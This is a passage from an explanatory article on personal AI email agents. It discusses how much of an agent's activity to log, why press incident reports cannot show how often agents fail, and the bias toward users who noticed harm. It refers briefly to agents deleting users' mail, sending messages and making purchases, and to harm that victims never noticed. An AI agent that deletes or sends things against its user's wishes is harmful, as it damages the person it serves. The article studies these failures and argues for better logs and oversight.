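But if an employee's personal agent sends a business email, the employer may have the email but not the instructions, drafts and approvals behind it, which are in the employee's account with the AI provider. A company investigating a leak like Mac's might therefore be unable to get the record that would explain it.

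These drawbacks justify keeping a smaller log, but not going without one. For most purposes it is enough to record a message's identifier, the time, the agent's decision and a short category for the reason, because Petrie can look up the message itself in her mailbox. She could keep these entries for perhaps 90 days, though she would then be unable to trace misses that take longer to emerge, such as an unpaid tax bill. Fuller details of anything the agent sent, bought or deleted are worth keeping longer, since there are far fewer of these actions and people are more likely to dispute them later.

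### What incident reports can't show

Press reports can't establish how often agents fail. *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, in Hindustan Times, cites a Sensor Tower estimate that more than 10 million people downloaded Muse in little over a month. If an agent with 10 million users made a serious mistake for one user in 100,000, journalists would have 100 people to interview. At one in 1,000, they would have 10,000. An article might quote four people in either case, so readers couldn't tell from it which rate was correct.

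Benning, who uses Instinct a lot, said it works perfectly 90% of the time. This is her honest impression, but she can count only the tasks whose results she saw.

The people in these stories are also unusual. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, Mac runs a startup, Vo founded an AI company and Stanton runs an investment firm. They adopt new products early, connect more accounts than most people would, and have an audience when something goes wrong. A retired teacher whose agent deleted her mail might tell only her daughter. Counting entries in incident databases doesn't correct for this. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Stanton and Vo, but both cite the same TechCrunch article.

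Companies could publish much better data from their own logs than incident reports provide. They know how many actions their agents take, so they could report the rate at which users reverse an action, complain about one or press stop. These figures would still leave out errors that nobody corrected.

Every user above learned of the failure from something visible, such as vanishing mail, an order confirmation or a colleague's screenshot. The file study is also biased toward harm that users noticed. Among cases where the user's awareness was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% and later in 10%. In the other 8%, they never knew. Those cases came from security researchers, since victims can't report harm they don't know about. The true share of unnoticed harm could be far higher.

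None of these incidents involves an agent overlooking something it should have caught. The closest is a case in which the agent succeeded. Saumya Saxena, who works for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in Bengaluru, told Mint that Instinct had found a tax notice in his email that he hadn't dealt with, asked for his login details and settled the matter. If Instinct had overlooked the notice, he might have heard about it months later from the tax office, and he would probably have blamed himself for not reading his email.
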